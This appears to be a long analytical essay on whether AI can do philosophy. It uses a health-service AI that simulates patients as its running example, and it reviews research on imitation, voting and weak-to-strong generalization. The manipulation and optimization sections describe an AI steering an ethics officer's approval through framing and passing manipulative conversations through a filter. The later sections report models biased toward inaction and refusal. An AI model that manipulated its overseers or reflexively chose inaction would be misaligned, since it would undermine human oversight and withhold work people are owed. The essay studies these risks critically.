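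Kaufman may well be right about why many people value philosophy, but the health service needs to know whether its blood-pressure conversations manipulate patients, and its system doesn't need a distinctive voice for that. Daniel Groll makes a related objection to comparing AI philosophy with an AI cure for cancer. He argues that a cure works on people who don't understand it, while a philosophy paper that nobody can appreciate is pointless. This is true of papers written for readers, but a correct answer about manipulation would protect patients who never read the argument for it, as long as somebody could tell it was correct.

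### Who had the idea?

Goldstein's thesis was his own, so his article doesn't show a model finding something new to say. A paper that the political scientist Yascha Mounk had Claude write comes closer, because Mounk started from five suggested topics. But one of his readers insisted that Mounk had written the paper himself, with a lot of help. Mounk had recognised which topic was most promising, directed Claude to John Stuart Mill's letters instead of the second chapter of *On Liberty*, and known which journal to imitate. The reader agreed that the result was a publishable article in a couple of hours, but thought Mounk's expertise explained much of it.

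Such choices take only a few words, but they can determine whether a paper succeeds. Suppose that writing a good paper takes six choices, each among five options of which only one works. Someone choosing at random would get all six right about once in 15,600 attempts. A model that made each choice correctly 80% of the time would get all six right 26% of the time, and at 95% it would do so 74% of the time. Real authors have more room for error, since they can go back and change the topic. But the example shows how a model without a supervisor could write fluent, well-informed papers that nearly always fail, and how a fairly modest improvement in its judgement could make the supervisor unnecessary. Newer models score better at judging critiques, which suggests that this improvement may be happening, though choosing a topic is a different task from judging a finished critique.

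In the documented cases, models write most of the prose, develop many of the arguments and can suggest topics. People have chosen the thesis or the topic, directed the work towards the right material, caught some of the errors and decided when a draft was good enough. So people have still done much of what Dai thought a model would find hard to learn from published philosophy, namely proposing good ideas and knowing when to change course. The cases don't show that models can't do these things, because Goldstein and Mounk weren't trying to limit their own involvement. It would be a better test if an entrant in the competition let a model choose its own thesis and reject its own bad drafts.

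## Can an imitator do better than the people it imitates?

In chess, where researchers can measure how strong a player is, a model trained only to predict players' moves can play better than the best of those players. A model that learned philosophy only by predicting philosophers might likewise do it better than the best of them, in which case people like Goldstein would not always have to supply the best ideas.

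### Chess models that outplayed their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on transcripts of human chess games from the website Lichess. They limited one model to games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. (New players on Lichess start at 1500, so 1000 is weak.) The models learned to predict the next character of a transcript, without being shown a board or told the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength settings, and the team calculated the model's rating from the results.

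The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, so they played better than everyone they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. It happened only when the models played at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from the options it considers likely. If *p* is the probability the model gives to a move, then at temperature *τ* it plays that move with a probability proportional to

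p^(1/*τ*)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. At 0.5, a 60–40 split between two moves becomes 69–31, and near 0 the model almost always plays the most likely move.

The team proved that transcendence is impossible at a temperature of 1 in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have made any given move. A perfect predictor then plays as an even mixture of the players, so its average result equals theirs and can't be higher than the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns the mixture into something like a vote. Weak players often see a decent move and sometimes blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes. For the model capped at 1000, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, and most of that gain came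 from a few positions.

The model capped at 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. The stronger players' choices were less varied, at least in the common positions where the team could measure this. On this explanation, voting removed the players' occasional mistakes but couldn't supply understanding that nearly all of them lacked. The team says its results are evidence of "just denoising of errors", not of new abstract reasoning.

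Philosophers also make occasional mistakes, such as misreading an opponent, using a word in two senses or forgetting a premise. They usually make these mistakes in different places, so a model might write philosophy with fewer of them than any of its sources. But choosing the likeliest next word isn't enough to achieve this, because philosophers who accept the same objection will phrase it differently, and the most common wording may not express the most common view. Developers can avoid this problem by having the model write many complete answers and counting how many reach each conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped language models answer reading-comprehension questions, but those answers are only a few words long.

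### Eleven judges with and without a shared bias

Imagine that eleven philosophers each judge whether a certain conversation is manipulative. Each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11−*k*), summed from *k* = 6 to 11

or about 0.75. (C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of eleven.) The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If each judge is independently right more than half of the time, then a larger group is more likely to get the right answer, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty.

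But if a shared bias lowers each judge's chance of being right to 0.3, the same formula gives the majority a chance of about 0.08, and adding judges lowers it further.

| | One judge is right | Majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 60% | 75% |
| Shared bias | 30% | 8% |

A model that has learned how often such judges give each verdict, and samples at a temperature of 1, will be right about as often as a single judge. On a question where the judges share a bias, it would be right three times in ten. Somebody who asked it several times would probably notice that the answers varied and look into it. At a temperature near zero, the model gives the majority's answer every time, so it is wrong every time on that question, and many people would take its consistency as a sign of reliability.

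Average scores can hide the problem. If the bias affects one question in five, a single judge is right on 54% of all questions and the majority on about 62%. Voting improves the total even though it lowers accuracy on the biased questions from 30% to 8%. With these numbers, voting raises the average as long as fewer than about 41% of the questions are biased. If most of the questions that AI systems face in unfamiliar situations are biased ones, their average score on familiar questions will be a poor guide to how well they do there.

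### Finding the right expert and combining what experts know

Averaging is one way an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it skill denoising and add two others, skill selection and skill generalization. To study them, they built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already know the answers. They created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts wrote.

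Denoising allowed a model trained on paragraphs by 100 experts to answer more than 80% of the questions correctly, even when each expert knew only 20% of the facts. This was possible because the experts' errors were random. Experts who were wrong about where somebody was born named many different places, so the right answer could be the most common one even if only a fifth of the experts gave it. On a yes-or-no question, the other four-fifths would all have given the same wrong answer, making it the most common.

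Skill selection means learning from whoever knows the subject. It can work even when everyone else shares a misconception, provided that experts write more about what they know. Suppose an ethicist is right about 80% of questions on consent and 40% of questions on advertising, while a marketing researcher has the opposite record. If half of the questions are on each subject, each person is right 60% of the time. If each also writes three-quarters of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text will be right 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% of the time, which beats both of them without any voting. If they write equal amounts on both subjects, the model will be right only 60% of the time, and if each writes three-quarters of the text on the other's subject, it will be right 50% of the time.

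For the case of two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can't beat both in this way unless, on average,

(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) × (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ) > 0

where *r* is how well each expert does on a question and *g* is the probability that the text about it comes from that expert. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and those experts mostly kept to what they knew, even if each knew only 1% of the facts.

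Selection probably works quite well for parts of philosophy. Most detailed writing about Kant's theory of space comes from people who have studied it, and a model can learn to answer as they do. Selection works less well for manipulation, because people in advertising, politics and self-help also write about it at length. The blood-pressure conversations raise a further difficulty because they involve persuasion by simulation, which is so new that the model has few or no experts on it to select.

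That leaves skill generalization, which means combining knowledge that is split between sources. Suppose one expert knows that Orla's teacher was Tam and another knows that Tam was born in Vesk. Neither can say where Orla's teacher was born, but a model that has read both might work it out. Abreu and colleagues trained a model until it knew nearly all the individual facts, and gave it up to 80,000 examples of combining two facts from the same expert's area. On questions that combined facts from different experts' areas, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on how often words occur together. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples of combining facts, so the model needed those examples as well as the facts themselves. When it could write out the intermediate step (Tam, in this example), it got more than 60% right.

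This is probably the most promising of the three routes for philosophy. Philosophers specialize, and few know both the literature on how doctors should frame a choice and the literature on what is wrong with profiling people. A model trained on both could check whether an objection to profiling also applies to the simulated patients. Jimenez-Cordero makes a similar prediction about AI working through combinations of objections and replies.

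Combining philosophical claims is harder than working out where Orla's teacher was born. The two facts about Tam are enough to answer that question, but an objection to profiling applies to the health service only if simulating a conversation is relevantly similar to profiling, and deciding whether it is requires philosophy. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery". If the case needs a concept that nobody has formed yet, combining existing concepts may not produce it.

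### How philosophers' opinions are spread

Whether voting would help in philosophy depends on how philosophers' errors are distributed. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the best data on their opinions, from a 2020 survey that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23%) completed. The percentages below include people who leaned towards an answer and people who accepted more than one.

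| Question | Most popular answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside our minds that we can know about? | Yes, 79.5% | No, only minds and ideas exist, 6.6% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes, 62.1% | No, 26.1% |
| May you push a man off a bridge to save five others? | Don't push, 56.0% | Push, 22.0% |
| Does judging that an act is wrong always motivate you? | Yes, 41.0% | No, 39.3% |
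| Which theory of right action is correct? | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1% |

A model that always gave the most popular answer would choose virtue ethics, although most philosophers aren't virtue ethicists. It would also answer that moral judgements always motivate people. That answer had 586 supporters and the opposite answer had 562, so the model's answer would be reversed if 13 respondents had switched sides. These results give little reason for confidence, and sampling at a low temperature would hide how divided philosophers are.

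Consequentialism, the third main theory of right action, has 30.6%. If only one of the three can be correct, then at most 37% of the respondents favour the correct one, so Condorcet's assumption that each judge is right more than half the time fails. The most popular answer could still be correct, as it was with the fictional birthplaces, if the mistaken philosophers had spread out randomly over many wrong answers. But there are only three main theories, and each has supporters who learned from one another, so 1,785 philosophers may amount to far fewer independent judges. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth, and they don't offer the results as a guide to which views are true.

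A survey can reveal these disagreements, but it is much worse at finding errors that everybody shares. Bourget and Chalmers looked for questions that at least half of the philosophers would be familiar with, and "Can true and relevant reasons manipulate somebody?" would have become familiar only after many people had started to doubt the usual answer. So philosophy probably resembles both rows of the judges' table. Voting should help with careless mistakes, which differ from author to author, and do harm where most authors share an assumption or intuition. If Williamson is right that people share a mental shortcut that misleads them about impossible cases, a vote on the largest prime will give the wrong answer however many philosophers take part.

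Even the visible disagreement may shrink when a model reproduces it. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, play each respondent. The model's average ratings were close to the human ones, differing by 8.4 points for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. The largest gap, about 25 points, was in the physicists' ratings of the claim that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and not the revelation of an underlying order.

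But the model's answers varied much less. The standard deviation of the human ratings was about 15 points larger for the physicists and 12 for the philosophers. People's ratings were often spread evenly across the scale or concentrated at one end, while the model's clustered around the middle of their range. The model's ratings of realist and anti-realist statements were also more coherent with each other. If everyone answers 50, the average is the same as if half answer 0 and half answer 100, but only in the second case are there two camps that could find each other's mistakes.

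The design explains part of the loss. For each physicist, the model was given only the person's field, years in research, and whether their work was experimental or theoretical, basic or applied. That was too little information to identify which physicists held extreme views. For the philosophers, the model was given the positions they had chosen, which makes the close averages less impressive. Newer models with fuller descriptions might do better. Still, a developer who hopes to get the wisdom of a crowd by having one model play 500 philosophers should first check that the simulated philosophers disagree as much as real ones do.

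Asking several companies' models would add variety only if the models made different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The models may well share mistakes, but these correlations alone don't establish it. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so all three models' errors subtract the same outcomes, which can make the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Two forecasters who picked probabilities independently at random, with a variance of 0.0625, would then have errors with a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

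*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives a more specific example. Four models gave 12,000 answers about writing systems, and they tended to make the same errors, over-attributing some features and under-attributing others. The paper attributes this to all four having learned from the same written record. That is plausible, but similar post-training could also produce similar errors, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists both as possible causes.

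### Students that beat a weaker teacher

So far the imitator has learned from many people at once. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could also outdo a single weak supervisor, because they expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could possibly do. Their measure of success was

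gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy.

On a set of 22 language tasks, including some on ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Also training GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is the task most like judging philosophy. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) notes that the students also struggled with chess puzzles and sometimes learned to mimic the teacher.

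Burns and colleagues thought that a strong model already has a good grasp of the task from pretraining, so the teacher's labels only need to bring it out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. Another theoretical paper, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), examines whether the student needs any advantage over the teacher. It studies teachers and students that are both simple linear models, and notes that a student trained on a limited number of the teacher's labels can't copy the teacher exactly, so it may not learn some of the teacher's errors. On either account, we'd expect the student to be less likely to learn haphazard errors than systematic ones.

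Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied one kind of systematic error. A teacher that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may partly rely on the background, and so misclassify a cow in a desert. In the linear models they analysed, the student always beats the teacher if it gets enough labels and such untypical cases are as common in the teacher's training data as in the examples the teacher labels for the student. If the two shares differ, the student can fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the gap between the shares grows. Experiments on real classification tasks supported the theory.

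The health service could have this problem. Suppose that 1% of the persuasive conversations its raters learned from involved simulation, but half of the conversations they now have to label do. The squared difference is then 0.24, and the theory allows at most 0.25. Liu and colleagues found that retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped a good deal. That makes sense if the student is confident because it has recognised the cow. Retraining might hurt if the student is confident because nearly every text it was trained on makes the same assumption.

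Burns and colleagues noted a more basic limitation of their experiment. GPT-4 had little reason to have learned how GPT-2-level models make mistakes, so copying the mistakes may have been harder for it than doing the task correctly. A model trained on human writing, however, is extremely good at predicting what people will say. A student that learns what the raters would call manipulation will fit their labels better than one that learns what manipulation is, just as a judge that copies its raters' shared mistake outscores a perfect one. The better a model is at imitating people, the more easily it can learn the raters' idea of manipulation.

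### When a program can check the answer

Voting and learning from a teacher both start from what people already believe. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, can go beyond those beliefs if the reward comes from a reliable check. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It had no human games to imitate, and its only reward was the result of each game. Zhang and colleagues mention that it far surpassed earlier champion programs. Their own models, which learned by imitation and had about a billion human games available, reached a rating of 1500.

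Mathematics has a similar check when the answer to a problem is known. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of a thousand, because hardly anybody has written about the method that works. In 5,000 attempts it has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 99%, of succeeding at least once. A common training method scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.001, so a successful attempt scores 0.999 and a failed one scores −0.001. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempt much more likely and those in the others slightly less likely. After enough rounds, a method that was almost absent from human text can become the model's usual one. A vote among the same attempts would have discarded the rare correct answer, because a vote favours the most common one.

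Skill gained through checked rewards can also help in a neighbouring field and pass to a student model that then outperforms its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger model learned from a small mathematics specialist trained with reinforcement learning. The student trained only on mathematics, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9 to 56.5, above the specialist's 51.8. A simpler way of copying the specialist raised the student's score to only 54.4 and lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 26.3 to 25.9, perhaps because it had picked up the specialist's limitations. However, science questions also have known answers, and Cooper and colleagues found that the long reasoning that models learn on mathematics made little difference when they judged philosophical critiques.

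Developers can't simply run the same procedure on philosophy with human checkers, because the problem with refereeing AI-written papers gets much worse when good attempts are this rare. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also one bad attempt in a hundred. Only 9% of the accepted attempts are then correct, so training will mostly reinforce bad attempts that the checker mistook for correct ones. A philosophy referee who accepted only 1% of bad arguments would be exceptionally good. The procedure can work in mathematics even when correct answers are rare, because mathematical checks almost never accept a wrong one.

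Some parts of philosophy can be checked reliably. A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from premises stated in formal logic, though not that the premises are true. Developers could also use success on checkable questions to choose which models to consult about the rest. Neither method helps the health service much with its central question. If one attempt in a thousand correctly explained why using simulation to choose which true statements to tell patients manipulates them, no program could identify that attempt, and a majority vote among the attempts would reject it.

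## Which unfamiliar cases matter for AI safety, and how do models handle them?

A vote among past judgements helps least with questions that people have never had to answer, and advanced AI systems will probably face many of those. Carlsmith bases his case for teaching AIs philosophy on this, starting from how people apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar situations.

### Philosophy as a way of extending concepts

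People learn a concept from a limited range of cases. They know what an honest witness or shopkeeper is, but they are less sure whether a company's chatbot is dishonest if it lets a customer believe she is talking to a person. Carlsmith compares the familiar cases to a model's training data. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution if it is unlike the cases in that data. A model's success on the data doesn't show how it will treat such a case. Philosophers deal with unfamiliar cases by proposing a general account of the concept, comparing it with their intuitions, and revising whichever they trust less. Sometimes they change the practice they started with, as when somebody who has always eaten meat decides that eating meat is wrong.

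AIs will have to do this too, for several reasons. Developers can test a system's motives in situations where misbehaviour would be harmless, but the system then has to behave well the first time it could do serious damage. AI may also change the world so much that people need help adapting their existing practices. Finally, developers give their systems human concepts to follow, such as "honest" and "harmless", but the systems know more and can do more than people, so they make decisions that no human has faced. The health service's system makes such decisions when it tries thousands of conversations on a simulated patient.

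### Why "human-like" and not "correct"

Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Even two people who start with the same values might disagree, because they might extend those values in different ways. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend them. People could still care a great deal about which way an AI uses, because one of them is their own, even if they can't describe it. Teaching an AI philosophy would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, where any rational being might reach the same answers. He leaves open whether philosophy has correct answers, but thinks AI safety shouldn't depend on there being any.

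This makes imitation look more attractive. If the goal is to reason as humans do, human writing is the obvious source to learn from, and a model that reasoned in some superior but alien way might be worse for the purpose. But Carlsmith's standard is the philosophy that humans would endorse *on reflection*, which may differ from what they have written so far. For example, after thinking about simulated patients, people might give up the idea that true and relevant reasons cannot manipulate anybody. If so, a model that faithfully reproduces the literature won't meet his standard.

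In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, Dai objects that people disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Dai argues that developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, perhaps with some compromise between them, and finds none of these options acceptable. Carlsmith partly anticipates this objection in the essay, saying that "whose philosophy?" is the same sort of question as "whose values?" and that the technical problem is similar whichever humans one picks. He seems right about the technical problem, but a health service with patients from many traditions would still have to choose whose idea of manipulation to use.

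Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do philosophy that humans would endorse from its disposition to actually do it. He expects the capability to arrive by default, because an AI that is better than humans at everything will also be better at this. A superintelligent system would know how people would extend their ideas about manipulation to a new case, but it might not act on that knowledge. For example, the health service's system might write an excellent memo on manipulation and still choose its conversations by a cruder rule, such as "say nothing false".

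"By default" also doesn't specify when the capability arrives. Carlsmith says that people may need it early, in the systems that help with safety research, and that getting it early may take deliberate work. Dai is more pessimistic and thinks AIs may fail to learn some important parts of human philosophy in time, even if they look competent.

Neither capability nor disposition has to be perfect. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and Carlsmith thinks the same could be true of a person and an AI. But the cases that most need philosophy tend to be borderline ones, where a slight difference between two concepts is most likely to produce opposite verdicts.

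### When asking a person doesn't help

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example. He thinks humans would, on reflection, care so much about whether they were manipulated that systematic manipulation by AIs would be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future. Philosophers agree about brainwashing but have no settled view of cases such as emotional rhetoric. Existing examples, such as parents influencing children or advertisers influencing customers, would also be a poor guide, because highly capable AIs would be far better than parents or advertisers at predicting and controlling people's responses.

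An AI that isn't sure whether something is manipulative could ask a person. Carlsmith argues that this may not work, because the situation may be too complicated for anyone to understand or there may be no time to ask. The hardest problem is that the AI may be able to predict how the person will answer each version of the question.

Suppose the system has to get approval for its conversations from the health service's ethics officer. It predicts that she will approve if it begins by explaining that the conversations contain only true statements about a drug that prevents strokes. It also predicts that she will refuse if it begins by explaining that it tried thousands of versions on a model of each patient. Both descriptions are accurate. Even if the system includes all the facts, their order and emphasis could still decide her answer. To choose a fair version, it needs a view about which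 ways of influencing her are acceptable, which is the kind of question it was supposed to ask her.

The system could show her its prediction. If she learns that her answer depends on which fact comes first, she has good reason to think longer and perhaps consult someone else. This would probably help in the blood-pressure case, which an ethics officer can understand. It would help much less if she couldn't follow the situation and had to rely on the system's summary.

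One commenter under Carlsmith's essay calls trying to get powerful AIs to do the right kind of philosophy "incredibly fraught", and adds that a world where the manipulation problem arises would already be absurdly dangerous. That may be a reason not to build such powerful systems. But the problem could also arise with much weaker ones, because a model doesn't need to be superintelligent to predict how one ethics officer will react to two versions of a memo.

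### How much depends on subtle philosophy?

Carlsmith thinks people sometimes exaggerate how much philosophy AI safety needs. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, copying itself out of its developers' control or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as wrong. A system can avoid them without a theory of manipulation.

People also often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe. They misjudge whether a remark was dishonest, or disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Such mistakes can do great harm, but Carlsmith counts them as existential only if they permanently set people on the wrong path. Less is at stake in some borderline cases. It may be unclear whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the features that make this unclear also give people less reason to value it as they value living things.

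His third limit concerns optimization, the pressure a system puts on a concept when it searches for the best way to achieve something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that nobody could build an AI that maximized paperclips, because its search would lead it to strange objects that it counted as paperclips but people wouldn't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the optimization a system will actually apply to it. An AI that tries not to lie doesn't have to be as honest as possible, so it has less reason to seek out cases where its concept of honesty fails.

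In the blood-pressure case, the optimization pressure is high even though nobody is maximizing non-manipulation. Suppose the system generates 5,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are manipulative, and its filter catches 99.5% of those while passing all the others. Five manipulative conversations and 4,000 acceptable ones get through. If the system picked one of the remaining conversations at random, it would manipulate the patient about once in 800 cases. But if manipulative conversations are the most effective and the system picks the most effective one, it will manipulate the patient every time. Carlsmith acknowledges this kind of problem, in which forbidding something pushes a system towards the nearest thing the rule doesn't forbid.

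Carlsmith suggests that people could first build AIs that reliably avoid obvious misconduct, then use them to help with subtler questions. Some questions can wait until then, such as how to govern the settlement of space, but he worries that questions about manipulation can't, because the AIs helping with the research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

Dai puts more weight on mistakes that people can't undo. Elsewhere he has contrasted philosophical errors with bad economic policies, which a society can probably recover from. He expects technology to keep advancing faster than philosophy, so people will gain new powers before they have the wisdom to use them. One such power could be the ability to fix their values permanently, known as value lock-in. Dai worries that many would lock in whatever they currently believe, to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. This could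 happen even if AIs only followed instructions.

Both writers agree that locking in wrong answers would be terrible, and Carlsmith explicitly makes an exception for that case. They disagree about how much to settle beforehand. Carlsmith thinks people need to take the next few steps well and have never known the whole path. But for most of history, a generation that made a philosophical mistake couldn't stop its descendants from correcting it. If AI makes that possible, people's past success without settled answers is weaker evidence than it seems that they can keep managing that way.

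A more optimistic view is that people will notice if AIs are bad at philosophy and won't trust them with such decisions, just as nobody would hire an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The analogy is shaky because a failed proof exposes bad mathematics, while people mostly judge moral advice by how sensible it sounds. In his comment under Carlsmith's essay, Dai imagines AIs that surpass humans in most areas but lag behind in philosophy, and thinks it would then be too late to stop. He later added one narrow way out, which is that the AIs themselves might realise they are bad at philosophy and understand what this means for strategy. He expects them to lack this insight by default, though it might be easier to teach than philosophy itself.

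### The same case in different words

A system that extends moral concepts to new cases should at least give the same verdict when someone describes an old case differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all of which now have successors, judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict. Another model then rewrote the posts in eleven ways. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the central conflict unchanged in all of them.

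Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. The models' verdicts also changed 4% to 13% of the time when the post was identical, so the edits may have had no effect. Retelling the story from a different point of view, either in the third person or as a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%.

Some of those changes could be reasonable. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a careful judge might discount a first-person account and take a neutral narrator's word for the same events. The additions meant to persuade are similar. Adding "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" made models blame the narrator more, but a history of overreacting is relevant evidence. It is harder to defend a change of verdict that comes from the format of the answer. In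 a smaller sample, the team varied whether models explained themselves before or after giving a verdict and where the instructions appeared, and the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. (The sample contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so it probably had more hard cases than the full set, and the 67.6% isn't directly comparable with the other figures.)

When the team added a version with no instructions, only 35.7% of the verdicts matched across all three set-ups. The scoring may explain part of this drop. A model had to sort the free-form replies into the five categories, and two people who sorted 100 replies themselves agreed on only 66% of them.

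Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answer. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold, because the way researchers presented the options had affected the results.

One result is encouraging for Dai's narrow way out. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, models changed their verdicts most on the cases where they also answered inconsistently when asked the same question repeatedly. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 across models. So a developer can get some warning that a verdict is fragile by repeating the question, without knowing which verdict is right.

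### Reversing what happens by default

Rewording keeps the situation the same, but other researchers change what will happen if you do nothing. Suppose you have hit a deer with your car, it is suffering badly, and your friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, your friend is waiting for your instructions, and the question is whether you will tell them to kill the deer. In the other, your friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" and then "no", while someone who thinks it should live answers "no" and then "yes". If you answer "no" both times, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

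In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 657 pairs like this and kept 218 for their benchmark. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist, and kept a pair only if at least one of these roles consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. They then gave the two versions of each remaining pair separately to eight models, without assigning them a philosophy.

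On average, the models chose inaction in both versions of 30% of the pairs. Within each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. The rate fell from 55% to 30% for Gemma 3, from 49% to 11% for Llama 3.1 and from 27% to 17% for Qwen3.5. In five other models, it ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. A model with a low rate can still have the opposite problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction in both versions of only 6% of the pairs, but intervention in both versions of another 23%.

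The first eight models chose inaction twice in only about 12% of the pairs left out of the benchmark. Their tendency to go along with whatever was already happening was therefore strongest when the moral theories disagreed. Moral theories will probably disagree about many unfamiliar cases, so this tendency could be strongest where AIs most need judgement.

If the health service asked a system with this tendency whether to start the simulated conversations, it might say "no". If the conversations were already due to begin the next day, it might also say "no" if asked whether to cancel them. Patients' treatment would then depend on whether an employee had already scheduled the campaign. In the second case, doing nothing lets the questionable campaign go ahead, so a habit of doing nothing may not give people the cautious AI they want.

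Choosing inaction twice may not always be a mistake. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with that view could refuse to have the deer killed and see no duty to stop a friend from killing it. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either action or inaction is morally better. A more serious problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that said "no" to every question would appear to have the strongest possible preference for inaction.

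Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models are biased toward inaction and, separately, toward the word "no". Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate needs help. "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?" are about the same choice. A model biased toward inaction will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, while one biased only toward the word "no" will answer "no" to both.

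Their first experiment compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. In dilemmas based on the same Reddit forum, switching between "yes" and "no" versions of a question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

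These models are old, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. For example, GPT-4o was one of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, but it had the lowest rate of double inaction in the OMIT experiments. The finding about where the biases come from may stay relevant for longer. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had strong biases towards inaction and "no". The version that had only been pretrained didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. So the biases apparently came from training the model to be a good chatbot, rather than from imitating what people write and how they choose.

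This supports Dai's suggestion that post-training could damage philosophical abilities a model learned in pretraining. But the evidence comes from only one family of models, and a model with no bias can still have poor judgement. A model that answered by tossing a coin would also show no preference for "no" or for inaction, but would contradict itself on half of the pairs.

### Does it help to reason first?

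Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of getting their original eight models to think before answering. The percentages are averages over the models:

| What the model had to do | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Give an answer, then argue against it | 40% | 5% | 54% |
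| Give an answer, then imagine the default reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |
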